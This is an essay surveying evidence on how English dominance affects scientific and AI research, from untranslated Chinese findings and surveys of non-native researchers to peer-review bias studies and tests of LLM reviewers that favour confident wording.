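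Missing a paper can matter a lot. In January 2004, as avian influenza spread through Asia, Chinese researchers reported in a Chinese-language journal that the H5N1 strain had infected pigs. Human and avian viruses can exchange genes inside a pig, and virologists feared that this could produce a strain that spreads between people. According to Cyranoski's *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals* (2004), the findings went largely unnoticed. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) learned of them seven months later, on August 20, when Chen Hualan, the director of China's national avian flu laboratory, mentioned them in a talk in Beijing. Officials had long expected the virus to reach pigs but did not know that it had, according to CIDRAP News' *H5N1 avian flu found in pigs, says Chinese expert* (2004).

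Once outsiders knew of the claim, they could start to check it. They asked whether the pigs were infected or had only picked up the virus on their snouts while rooting in contaminated ground, and when this had happened. Chen had told journalists of cases in 2003 and 2004, but Chinese officials then confirmed only the 2003 cases.

Language was only one obstacle. WHO had an office in Beijing, where it must have been easy to find someone who could read a Chinese veterinary journal. Chinese officials said they had made the finding public earlier in the year, while FAO said it had received no official report, according to CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004). A formal notice in any language would have solved the problem. An English version of the paper might have too, but only if someone had been looking for it.

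*Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021) examines how much useful conservation evidence is published in languages other than English. More than 60 researchers screened 419,679 peer-reviewed papers from 326 journals in 16 of these languages, looking for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234. An existing database held 4,412 English studies that met the same criteria, so the other languages contributed 22 percent of the combined total.

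The non-English studies often covered places and animals that the English ones did not. On a map divided into two-degree squares, English studies covered 952 squares and non-English studies added 238, an increase of 25 percent. They also increased the number of bird species covered by 217, or 32 percent, the number of mammal species by 9 percent, and the number of amphibian species by 5 percent. In six of the twelve languages with enough data, the number of usable studies per journal was rising.

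In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies tended to have weaker designs than English ones. For instance, a study might record an animal population only after a measure took effect, with no earlier figure and no untreated site for comparison. Spanish and Portuguese studies were about as strong as English ones. Leaving out the other languages therefore excludes some weak evidence, but it also excludes good evidence and the only evidence for many places and species.

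These results apply only partly to AI. A conservation measure that works in Hungary may fail in Brazil, so local studies are hard to replace. But a method for training a neural network works the same way everywhere, and a good result in a Chinese-only paper has a fair chance of also appearing in an English one. Research on how a model behaves for people who write in a particular language is more like conservation research, because findings for one language may not hold for another.

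### AI research in English and Chinese

The AI research that most of the world knows is almost entirely in English. According to Lepp and Smith, the 100 highest-ranked computer science publications in Scimago, a public ranking, all publish only in English. Scimago uses data from Scopus, so it omits any journal that Scopus leaves out, however good. But a broader ranking would probably look much the same near the top, because the leading AI conferences accept papers only in English.

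Preprints are hardly more varied in language. About 1 percent of papers on arXiv, which also covers physics and mathematics, are in languages other than English, according to a Slashdot summary of a January 2026 *Nature* news report. When those papers were submitted, arXiv required only the abstract to be in English, so authors were free to write the rest in another language. In February 2026 it began to require papers to be in English or come with a full English translation, so later figures will partly reflect that rule.

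AI also has a Chinese-language literature, which is much harder to measure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which tracks research for American policymakers, added CNKI to a collection of otherwise mostly English sources. CSET's *Counting AI Research* gives publication trends both with and without CNKI, because including it can change the results.

More recent data are less helpful. Our World in Data, a research site at Oxford, charts the world's AI publications with figures from CSET. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) covered publications in English and Chinese. By April 2026, the chart of the same name (2026) covered only articles with an English title or abstract, and according to its notes, many Chinese journals were missing from the underlying sources. The two versions therefore aren't comparable, even though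 they share a title. The new version can include Chinese papers with English abstracts, so it doesn't measure research in English, and it can't be used to work out how much AI research is in Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

Studies of Chinese science often include only papers in English. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) excludes papers in other languages, partly because no comprehensive multilingual index exists. It puts the English share of academic publishing at 80 to 95 percent, depending on the field, but warns that its analysis omits China's large Chinese-language output.

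Counts by country cannot replace counts by language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in both AI publications and citations, with 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The report assigns papers to countries by the location of the authors' institutions. Its figures make it hard to argue that English keeps Chinese researchers as a group out of the field, but they provide no information about those who publish only in Chinese.

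None of these figures measures how often researchers in China fail to reproduce a safety result and report the failure only in a Chinese journal. To find out, someone would have to screen Chinese AI journals for such reports, as Amano and colleagues screened conservation journals.

### The case for one place to look

Some scientists think the benefits of a common language outweigh these losses. *Open access for the non-English-speaking world* notes that anyone who masters English can read 90 percent of recent articles in MEDLINE. *Bioinformatics in Español* argues for more science in Spanish, but grants that a single language gives researchers standard technical terms and spares them confusion. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano and his co-authors also accept that English has helped science advance, but they describe how it burdens non-native speakers.

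The argument is particularly strong for error-checking. When a field publishes in one language, a researcher who doubts a result can search for failed replications once, and if she publishes one of her own, everyone who relied on the original can read it. With 16 languages, she would need a team. The conservation project had a team, and its members still had to screen about 340 papers for every study they could use. Few people who doubt a single claim about a language model could do that much work.

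AI research comes close to the ideal of publishing in one language, at least among its best-known papers. A second language would scatter the evidence but bring in critics who can't work in English. Whether that would expose more errors depends largely on how many such critics there are. Counting papers can't establish that number, because most of these critics have none in the databases.

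## What surveys and review records show about non-native authors

Surveys can record work that databases miss, such as time spent reading an article that the researcher never cites. In 2021, Tatsuya Amano of the University of Queensland and his co-authors surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. Every respondent had published at least one paper in English as first author, so the survey leaves out anyone whom language barriers had kept from publishing such a paper.

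The team chose the nationalities to separate the effect of language from that of national wealth. Average English proficiency is low in Japan, which is rich, and in Bangladesh and Nepal, which are not. It is moderate in Spain, which is rich, and in Bolivia and Ukraine, which are poorer. The comparison group came from Britain, which is rich, and Nigeria, which is poorer. The team classified proficiency by nationality, so a Japanese ecologist with perfect English counts as a low-proficiency reader.

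### Hours of extra work

Respondents recalled how long they had taken to read and understand the latest English article they had read in their field. Among those who had published only one English paper, people from countries with low English proficiency needed 91 percent more time than native speakers (margin of error 61 to 125 percent), and people from moderate-proficiency countries needed 47 percent more (19 to 78 percent). The gap persisted among experienced researchers, especially those from low-proficiency countries.

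The respondents also estimated how long the same article would have taken them to read in their first language. Non-native speakers of English gave shorter times than native speakers, which counts against the idea that they are slower readers in general. But most of the non-native speakers were guessing, because the article had not been translated into their language.

The pattern was different for writing. Beginners from countries with moderate English proficiency took 51 percent longer than native speakers to write a first draft, while those from low-proficiency countries took only 30 percent longer. The gap disappeared among experienced researchers. At every career stage, the moderate group took 94 percent longer to prepare a talk and the low group took 38 percent longer. If proficiency alone determined these times, the low group should have been the slowest, so national habits or standards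 probably matter too.

The largest ratios concern journals. About 38 percent of the moderate group and 36 percent of the low group said a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of the English, against 14 percent of native speakers. Both groups thus reported such rejections about 2.5 times as often as native speakers, though authors don't always know why a journal turned them down. About 43 percent of each group said reviewers or editors often asked them to improve their English during revision, against 3.4 percent of native speakers. This ratio, 12.5, is so high partly because native speakers hardly ever get this request, and a request to fix the English is much less serious than a rejection.

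These reading times give a rough idea of what a long safety document costs a slower reader. As an illustration, suppose that a native speaker reads a 200-page system card at three minutes a page:

reading time = pages × minutes per page × ratio

The native speaker needs 10 hours. A reader from a moderate-proficiency country needs almost 15 hours and one from a low-proficiency country about 19, using the survey's ratios for researchers with one English paper. The three minutes per page are an assumption, and the ratios come from short articles in the reader's own field. A slow reader might speed up after 50 pages because a system card repeats its vocabulary, or she might tire. Someone whose job is to check the card can spend nine extra hours on it, but the extra time could put off a volunteer. It also matters when debate moves fast. Mowshowitz published his objection to Anthropic's November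 release after two days, when a reader who needed 19 hours would have only just finished the card.

### Questions that philosophers don't ask

A larger survey covers philosophy, which depends even more on wording. *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy* (Peters, Cimendereli and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 1,615 philosophers, from undergraduates to full professors, who lived in 68 countries and spoke 80 native languages. Respondents rated their own English on a standard European scale, which is a better measure than nationality. The comparisons adjust for academic position, region and how important the native language is to the respondent's career.

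Non-native speakers reported about 34 percent more time to read an article of 10 to 15 pages, 2.02 hours against 1.51. The figure depends heavily on proficiency:

| Self-rated English | Extra reading time compared with native speakers |
|---|---|
| Advanced or proficient | 24% |
| Upper intermediate | 83% |
| Intermediate or below | 112% |

The bottom group is only 4.4 percent of the sample. *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy*, a blog post by Peters, Inarimori and colleagues for other philosophers, gives "twice as long" as the figure for non-native speakers in general. In the full study, that figure holds only for the bottom group.

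The survey found no significant gap in drafting time, and non-native speakers tended to report slightly shorter times. Peters and colleagues suspect that these speakers finish a rough draft quickly and leave the polishing to proofreaders or software. People who found drafting hardest may also have left the field before the survey.

The answers about asking questions bear most directly on scrutiny. Among non-native speakers, 65 percent had at some point not asked a question at an English-language event because they lacked confidence in their English, compared with 16 percent of native speakers. Even in the most proficient group, the figure was about 60 percent. More than a third of non-native speakers had stayed away from such an event altogether, compared with 5 percent of native speakers. Philosophers with strong feelings about English were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the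 true percentages may be lower. But asking a question after a talk is one of the easiest ways to challenge a claim, and lower percentages would still mean that many challenges are never made.

Sitian Liu, a Chinese member of the team, writes in the blog post that when a Chinese text is unclear, "we might blame the author", but when an English one is unclear, "we often blame ourselves". A reader who does this could mistake a developer's vague sentence for a gap in her own vocabulary.

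Of the non-native speakers, 88 percent also said that using English so much had at some time reduced their ability to discuss philosophy in their own language. Someone who can follow an English argument may therefore struggle to explain what is wrong with it to colleagues who can't. By late 2024, some non-native speakers were already using AI tools to understand English articles, and their odds of doing so were about seven times those of native speakers.

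### Papers that English counts miss

In *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) asked the same 908 environmental scientists how many papers they had published. Women had published up to 45 percent fewer English-language papers than men, and women from poorer, non-English-speaking countries had published up to 70 percent fewer than male native English speakers from rich countries. The first figure compares genders, and the second combines differences in gender, language and national income, so neither isolates the effect of language, though news reports could easily mistake them for that.

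The team attributes a further 15 percent reduction to being a non-native speaker, on top of the reduction for being a woman. This understates the effect of language in the team's model, because the model multiplies the effects and the size attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added. For a researcher of average experience, the coefficients imply that low national English proficiency alone is associated with about 33 percent fewer English papers, being a woman with 36 percent fewer, and coming from a poorer country with 27 percent fewer. Together they leave 0.67 × 0.64 × 0.73, or about 31 percent, of the baseline output, which matches the headline reduction of 70 percent.

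When the team counted papers in every language, the language gap for researchers of average experience disappeared. Those from moderate-proficiency countries had published about 23 percent more papers than native speakers, and those from low-proficiency countries had published about the same number. The combined gap shrank from 70 percent to a little over 20 percent, and most of the remaining gap was between women and men.

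The results don't prove that language causes the difference. Non-native speakers who had lived longer in English-speaking countries published more in English, but they may also have made useful contacts there. The survey did not cover job titles or types of institution, and it included few people who had left science.

### What journals' own records show

Journal records show how many papers were rejected, whereas an author may blame her English for a rejection that had other causes. *Peer review perpetuates barriers for historically excluded groups* (Smith, Davis and colleagues, 2023) pooled records of 312,740 biology manuscripts from 31 earlier studies, covering more than 640 journals. Authors in countries where English is not a primary language had lower acceptance rates and tried more journals before one accepted their paper.

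These countries also tend to be poorer, and many are in Asia, where authors fared worst. Smith and colleagues therefore put continent, language and a UN index of health, education and income into one model. Each still helped to predict whether a journal finally accepted a paper. None clearly predicted reviewers' scores, though only a few of the studies had recorded them. Both the survey answers and the records show that non-native speakers have more papers rejected, but the records don't confirm that English was the reason.

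Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical model of this kind cannot compare papers of equal quality. A laboratory with less money may run smaller experiments and write weaker papers in any language, and its topic may appeal less to international journal editors. The label "country where English is a primary language" is also crude, because their rule includes any country with English as an official language, such as Nigeria.

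The gap is widest at the most selective journals. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) covers Sam Zhang and Aaron Clauset's analysis of 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2016 to 2020. The journals accepted 8.3 percent of papers from the United States and Canada and 2.5 percent of those from China. The editors' first screening and peer review contributed about equally to this gap.

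Prestige explains part of this gap but probably not all of it. The two journals accepted 11.6 percent of papers from the most prestigious fifth of institutions and 3.4 percent from the least prestigious two-fifths. If only prestige mattered, they would have accepted about 3.4 percent of Chinese papers even if every one had come from the bottom two-fifths, but they accepted 2.5 percent. Zhang and Clauset suggest another cause: Chinese institutions pressed and sometimes paid their researchers to publish in famous journals, which may have brought in many papers that didn't fit.

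Their study provides little evidence about language itself because it sorted authors by country and surname. It found a disadvantage even for researchers in the West with Chinese surnames, many of whom write excellent English or grew up speaking it. Language could have affected how editors treated the others, but it can't fully explain the disadvantage if a surname is associated with worse results among people who work in the same country. Clauset cautions that the results do not prove deliberate bias.

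In *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so its quality cannot explain differences between their recommendations. They used 204,718 submissions to 60 physics and engineering-related journals from one publisher. When one reviewer came from the corresponding author's country and another did not, the compatriot was 4.78 percentage points more likely to recommend something other than rejection.

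Authors don't have equal access to reviewers from their own country. Compatriots made up 30 percent of reviewers for American authors, 27 percent for Chinese authors, 14 percent for Indian authors, and less for authors from most other countries. The effect on a typical author is small. Multiplying the roughly 17-point gap between American and Indian authors by compatriots' extra leniency gives less than one extra favorable recommendation per hundred reviews. The study doesn't show why compatriots are more lenient. They may forgive familiar mistakes in English, know the author's work, or care more about local topics.

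Other evidence points toward fair treatment. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to analyze correspondence between reviewers and authors at *Nature Communications*. The researchers found that the pattern of reviewing varied little with broad attributes of the author team, which they regard as consistent with relatively impartial evaluation. But they studied only papers that the journal published, so their data would exclude anyone whose paper was rejected because of unfair reviews.

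### ICLR before and after ChatGPT

Few journals release the reviews of papers they reject, but the AI conference ICLR does, so researchers can see what its reviewers objected to. Lepp and Smith collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers from 2018 to 2024. They trained a program on reviews that graduate students had labeled by hand, then used it to classify every sentence by topic and as praise, criticism or neither. The average review had 29 sentences. About two criticized the clarity of the writing, and fewer than one praised it.

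Their regression has this form, in words:

rating = average + effect of where the authors work + effects of the reviewer's other comments + whatever is particular to the paper + chance

The analysis tests whether a paper gets a lower rating when more of its authors come from a given group of countries, even if its reviewers made the same number of comments about accuracy, novelty, thoroughness and so on. Lepp and Smith ran the same analysis for the number of sentences that criticize or praise the writing. One of their groups is countries whose applicants must take an English test to enter Stanford. It includes Nigeria, which Smith and colleagues' rule would classify as English-speaking.

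The table gives the effects in standard deviations, before and after ChatGPT became available:

| Outcome | English-test countries | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | −0.042, then −0.026 | −0.038, then −0.015 | −0.031, then −0.003 |
| Criticism of the writing | +0.022, then +0.011 | +0.026, then +0.005 | +0.021, then +0.007 |
| Praise of the writing | −0.018, then −0.008 | −0.029, then −0.018 | −0.031, then −0.027 |

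Before ChatGPT, all nine effects went against the authors and were statistically significant, but they were small. One standard deviation of the ratings is 1.75 points, so the largest penalty in the top row is about 0.07 of a point on a ten-point scale for a typical difference in the mix of authors. That would matter only for papers near the line between acceptance and rejection.

The method may understate the penalty. It holds the reviewer's other comments constant to remove real differences between papers. But a reviewer who distrusts an author because of clumsy English may also find more fault with the experiments, and the regression would then count that extra criticism as a real difference between papers.

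All nine effects were closer to zero after ChatGPT. Lepp and Smith call the change muted, because for most groups the margins of error before and after overlap. The exception is the rating of papers from China, which reviewers no longer marked down measurably. But requiring the margins not to overlap is a strict test. When the coefficients are compared directly, the drop in the rating penalty for Asian institutions is also significant, though this group includes China. The rating penalty fell by about two-fifths for the English-test countries, three-fifths for Asia and nine-tenths for China, though it was small to begin with. The effect on praise for the clarity of Chinese papers hardly changed.

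Authors' use of ChatGPT may not have caused the improvement. Some reviewers also began to write their reviews with it, and LLM-written reviews may criticize grammar less than human ones do.

### How reviewers guess who wrote a paper

To learn why any penalty remained, Lepp and Smith interviewed 13 researchers whose first language is not English and one area chair who had been with the conference since its founding. Most of the 13 had moved abroad for study or work. Interviews with 14 volunteers can help explain how people reach a judgment, but not how common an attitude is.

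Several reviewers said that missing plurals, wrong tenses and very long sentences suggested to them a non-native author, often one from China, and therefore weaker or less original science. Most of these reviewers were non-native speakers themselves. One reviewer from China said he graded papers more harshly when he believed their authors were in China, and that he avoided the phrases he associated with Chinese authors in his own papers.

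Even when ChatGPT had corrected a paper's grammar, some reviewers took its ChatGPT-like style (words like "delve", flowery language and repetition) as a sign of a non-native author. Concise prose with plenty of jargon suggested a native speaker and an expert. One reviewer explained her distrust of AI-sounding papers by asking, "if you can't make your writing right, then how can I trust you?" She then laughed, because she had just said much the same about papers with grammatical errors.

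In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp says that such guesses are partly "tools for efficiency". A reviewer with six papers and a deadline can judge the writing faster than the proofs. If Lepp is right, giving reviewers more time might help authors as much as better editing software would, but no one at ICLR has tested this.

The guesses affect reviewers as well as authors. The researcher who felt freer to contest a review written in broken English expected the same advantage over one that sounded like ChatGPT. A non-native reviewer who finds a real flaw may therefore lose the argument whether she writes the report herself or asks an LLM to polish it.

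The interviews also suggest that translation alone will have a limited effect. None of the interviewees used ChatGPT to translate their work into their first language, and they laughed at the suggestion. Most associated computer science in languages other than English with lower quality. One had written up a project in Spanish and thought nobody had ever read it, including the advisers.

### Papers about languages other than English

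Two of Lepp and Smith's interviewees suspected that reviewers valued their work less because it was about a language other than English. Such a bias would differ from bias against non-native authors, since it would also affect a native English speaker who studies Korean. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in 15,645 reviews from conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

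They counted a comment as biased if it judged a paper by the language it studied rather than by what it set out to do. A reviewer can fairly ask for tests in Japanese if a paper claims that its method works in any language, but not if it claims only to study Korean. An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged bias in 14.79 percent of the 676 reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and 0.37 percent of the 12,125 reviews of papers on English.

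The higher figure includes undue praise, such as welcoming a paper only because it covers a neglected language. Of the non-English papers' reviews, 71 contained an unfair penalty and 31 undue praise. Counting only penalties, the rate was 10.5 percent for reviews of non-English papers and 0.35 percent for reviews of English papers, still about a 30-fold difference. In a sample that the researchers labeled by hand, 62 percent of the penalties were demands that the result hold for more languages. Reviewers of English papers could have demanded the same but rarely did. Other reviewers of non-English papers dismissed the work as too narrow to matter, asked why anyone would choose that language, or wanted a test in English before believing the result.

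The researchers checked the LLM against human judgments of 529 comments. At least three specialists had labeled each comment, and they agreed substantially but not perfectly. The model scored 87.4 out of 100 on macro F1, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and gives equal weight to penalties, praise and neutral comments. Its most common mistake was missing bias.

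That score doesn't apply exactly to the full set of reviews. About one in six test comments was biased, compared with fewer than one in sixty of all reviews, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags when true cases are rarer. False alarms are also more likely in reviews that discuss language a lot, such as reviews of a study on Korean. But even if a third of the flags on non-English papers were wrong, the rate of bias for those papers would still be more than 25 times the rate for English papers. Most of the reviews were of accepted papers, so the true rate may be higher.

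A paper showing that a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Portuguese could face the same objections. Reviewers might ask for tests in ten more languages or say that the finding matters to too few people, even though the finding alone would refute a claim about Portuguese speakers.

### What double-blind review hides

Double-blind review should reduce the disadvantage that comes from an author's surname or little-known university, but editors often still see both. At the journals in one of the studies that Smith and colleagues pooled, editors knew who the authors were when deciding which papers to send out for review, even if the authors had chosen double-blind review.

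Evidence on how well double-blind review works is thin. Smith and colleagues had 225,249 manuscripts for this question, but they came from four studies, only one of which experimentally assigned papers to single-blind or double-blind review. The gap between authors from more and less developed countries was smaller among those who chose double-blind review, but those authors may have differed in other ways, such as how good they thought their papers were.

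Under double-blind review, reviewers still see a paper's prose, topic, cited works and the language of its data. In *‘Linguistic snobbery’ in peer review ‘hurts new researchers’* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Michael Mu, a Chinese-Australian sociologist, says that double-blind reviewers called his English "stilted" and that some asked him to remove references to his earlier publications in Chinese. His account doesn't show how often this happens, but removing such references makes it harder for later readers to find the Chinese work and check it.

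### The dispute over linguistic injustice

Scholars of academic writing disagree about whether these findings amount to an injustice. In 2016 the applied linguist Ken Hyland called linguistic injustice a myth. In a line that Peters and colleagues quote, he wrote that "academic English is no one's first language". He argued that dividing writers into native and non-native speakers is too crude, that novices of every background struggle to write for journals, and that experience, training and contact with other researchers matter more than a first language.

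Stephen Politzer-Ahles, a linguist, and several colleagues replied the same year. They argued that non-native speakers carry an extra burden even though some native speakers also struggle, and that a non-native author who succeeds may still have worked harder for the same result. Bettina Schnell, of Comillas Pontifical University in Spain, describes the debate as ongoing.

Later evidence supports Hyland on several points. The gap in writing time closes with experience, and among philosophers it doesn't appear at all. Native speakers have trouble too. In the philosophers' survey, 38 percent of them had been told to improve their English, and 29 percent had felt ridiculed for it, some because of a regional or working-class accent. Reviewers' penalties at ICLR are small, and the ratings penalty for authors in China has almost disappeared.

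But the effects of experience are hard to separate from those of language, because people who find English hardest also have the most trouble gaining experience. Those who give up disappear from the surveys, so practice seems to have solved the problem for those who remain. Proficiency doesn't remove every difference either. Even the non-native philosophers with the best English had more than three times native speakers' odds of reporting a rejection over their English.

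Surveys can't settle the part of the dispute that is about fairness. Someone who thinks a fair system judges only the finished paper will see less injustice than someone who also counts the hours it took. Both sides have argued mainly about authors, but experience affects reading and writing differently. An ecologist from Japan who has published many papers in English can expect to draft the next one about as fast as a British colleague, but will probably still take longer to read the paper she wants to challenge.

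## Experiments on how reviewers judge language

Surveys and journal records can't separate the effect of a paper's English from that of its quality, and neither can measurements of the text itself. In *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière compared accepted and rejected submissions to AI conferences and found that the accepted ones scored lower on two measures of readability. This may be because strong papers contain more technical material, rather than because reviewers like papers that are hard to read.

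An experiment can separate the effect of a paper's language from the effect of its science by giving reviewers the same science in two kinds of English. If the scores differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause. Economists have studied discrimination the same way, by sending employers identical résumés under different names. But it is hard to change a paper's English without also changing its claims.

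### Grammar and human reviewers

Politzer-Ahles and his colleagues proposed such an experiment in their 2016 reply to Hyland. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali published one in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020). They edited four real abstracts on language and communication disorders into standard academic English. For the non-standard versions, one native Chinese speaker translated the abstracts into Chinese and another translated them back. The team then corrected any changes to the science and made sure the English was understandable but clearly non-standard. In one abstract, "bilingual children" became "bilingual child". The team deliberately made this English worse than that of most non-native scholars they knew.

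Researchers in the field were asked to rate each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale, as if reviewing for a conference. Of the 102 people who responded, only 37 rated all four abstracts and another 16 rated some. Because of an error in the survey, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, so only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions.

The non-standard versions got lower ratings. In the team's preregistered analysis, the coefficient was −1.34 (p = .048, just under the usual .05 cutoff). If the model used the common logistic scale, the odds of a given rating or better were about a quarter of the odds for standard English (e^−1.34 ≈ 0.26). But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 99 percent of the odds for standard English, so the true penalty could be very large or close to zero.

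The result also depends on which answers are included. The difference was no longer statistically significant among the people who rated all four abstracts (p = .184), or for the two abstracts that appeared in both versions (p = .209). Only one of those two clearly did worse in non-standard English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their data "preliminary" and the effects "statistically inconclusive". They didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well, and they recommended that any repeat take place at a real conference.

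### Accent and believability

Researchers also present and criticize work aloud at conferences and seminars, where listeners can hear their accents. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010), 28 native speakers of American English listened to trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" and marked on a 14-centimeter line how likely each was to be true. The participants knew the speakers were only reading sentences the experimenter had written. They still rated statements as more likely to be true when native speakers read them, with an average mark of 7.59 centimeters, compared with 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for those with a heavy one. Lev-Ari and Keysar argued that listeners mistook the effort of understanding the speech for doubt about the statement.

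In another experiment, they told 27 new listeners that hard-to-understand speech might affect their judgment. These listeners believed mildly accented speakers as much as native ones but still believed heavily accented speakers less.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, Souza and Markman (2013) attempted a direct replication and found no difference in credibility. Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) acknowledged in a conference abstract that the finding had "not always been replicated". They did find the effect that year in a study of 220 British listeners and Polish-accented English, but it was smaller among listeners who had first heard some stories in that accent.

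*The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Polish study with the same recordings, 216 participants and a plan registered in advance. Accent had no effect on belief. Listening to the accent beforehand did not improve comprehension either, so these listeners may have found it easy to follow from the start. If so, Lev-Ari's explanation could still be right for accents that are harder to understand. But *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) used strong accents from 16 countries. Italian listeners rated the foreign speakers less favorably as people, but this bias did not affect how true they thought the statements were.

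Accent may matter more when a listener has to trust the speaker. In *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, Israeli participants heard a proposal from a Palestinian delegate. When he spoke Hebrew with a heavy Arabic accent, they thought him less competent and less warm, and therefore liked his proposal less. A researcher who says after a talk that a safety test is flawed also asks listeners for some trust. But none of these experiments tested technical criticism, and the evidence on plain factual statements is too mixed to assume that an accent would make her less credible.

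### Cautious wording and human reviewers

Writers also differ in how certain they sound. In linguistics, hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", and boosters are words that strengthen one, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates".

Reviewers working in the United States for leading journals in management and applied psychology seem to prefer hedged writing. In *What might get published in management and applied psychology?*, Bajwa, Langer and colleagues (2019) wrote an introduction to an imaginary paper on using big data to assess workers' personalities, then made a second version by hedging 17 phrases. For example, "research has found" became "research has attempted to find". Each of 96 such reviewers read one version. On a five-point scale from clear rejection to acceptance without changes, the hedged version averaged 2.82 and the plain one 2.48. Both scores mean that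 the paper needs major revision, but the hedged version was closer to "promising" and the plain one to "doubtful".

The difference is modest, at 0.41 standard deviations. Bajwa and colleagues also used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The reviewers didn't seem to notice the hedges and, if anything, found the hedged version less fuzzy.

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from medicine. A simulated review exercise with 125 surgeons found a modest link between writing style and recommendations to publish. The surgeons were least favorable to abstracts in a promotional style.

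### Testing AI reviewers with 504 papers

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program classified 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. An AI reviewer here means an LLM that receives a paper with reviewing instructions and returns comments and scores.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how such reviewers respond to language. They drew 504 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of ICLR 2026's 21 subject areas, and removed the authors' names. They then had an LLM, Claude Opus 5, rewrite every paper in four styles: native, non-native, confident and cautious.

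The instructions for native and non-native style came from linguists' research on how the two groups write. The non-native versions have a narrower vocabulary and fewer kinds of sentence, but no mistakes. Where a native version has "rests on two central properties", the non-native one has "is based on two main properties". The confident and cautious versions differ mainly in hedges and boosters. The team illustrated this with a sentence from their own paper:

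- Confident: "For confidence, flips clearly favor the high-confidence version."
- Cautious: "For confidence, flips tend to favor the high-confidence version."

The team instructed the model not to alter any result, number, citation or technical term, and ran automated checks on the rewrites. Between 57 and 80 percent of sentences were unchanged, depending on the version. Each rewrite scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to its original. On a stricter test of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters from the texts narrowed that gap by more than half.

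Six LLMs then reviewed each version of each paper separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The team chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that none could have learned which papers ICLR accepted, but newer models may behave differently.

### Confidence matters more than native style

For each pair of versions, the researchers counted how often one scored higher than the other. A ratio of 2 means the version named first scored higher twice as often as the other. They also counted the papers for which only one version scored above 4.5, which they treated as the threshold for acceptance.

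| AI reviewer | Native vs. non-native, ratio of wins | Confident vs. cautious, ratio of wins | Accepted only in the confident version | Accepted only in the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
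| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

None of the preferences between native and non-native style is statistically significant. All six preferences for confident wording are.

The ratios leave out ties, which were common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of papers, the cautious version higher for 6 percent, and the two equally for the rest. The average gap between the two versions ranged from about 0.1 of a point for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM 4.7. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL hardly ever changed their verdict because they scored nearly everything well above the line.

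Some of the changed verdicts are due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash often gives the same paper quite different scores on different runs. Its scores favored neither native nor non-native versions, yet about 11 percent of papers passed only in one version and about 11 percent only in the other. The difference between the last two columns is therefore a better measure of the bias. It is about 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 for GLM 4.7 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

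One possible reason native style made no difference is that the rewrites were too alike. To check this, the team repeated the test on 126 papers, telling the models to give heavy weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 now chose the native version 6.8 times as often as the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 4.3 times as often, so these models could tell the styles apart. GLM 4.7 still showed no preference, which makes its earlier result less informative.

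Confidence also mattered more than native-sounding English when the team varied both together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident non-native version above the cautious native one for 24 percent of papers, and the cautious native version higher for 4 percent.

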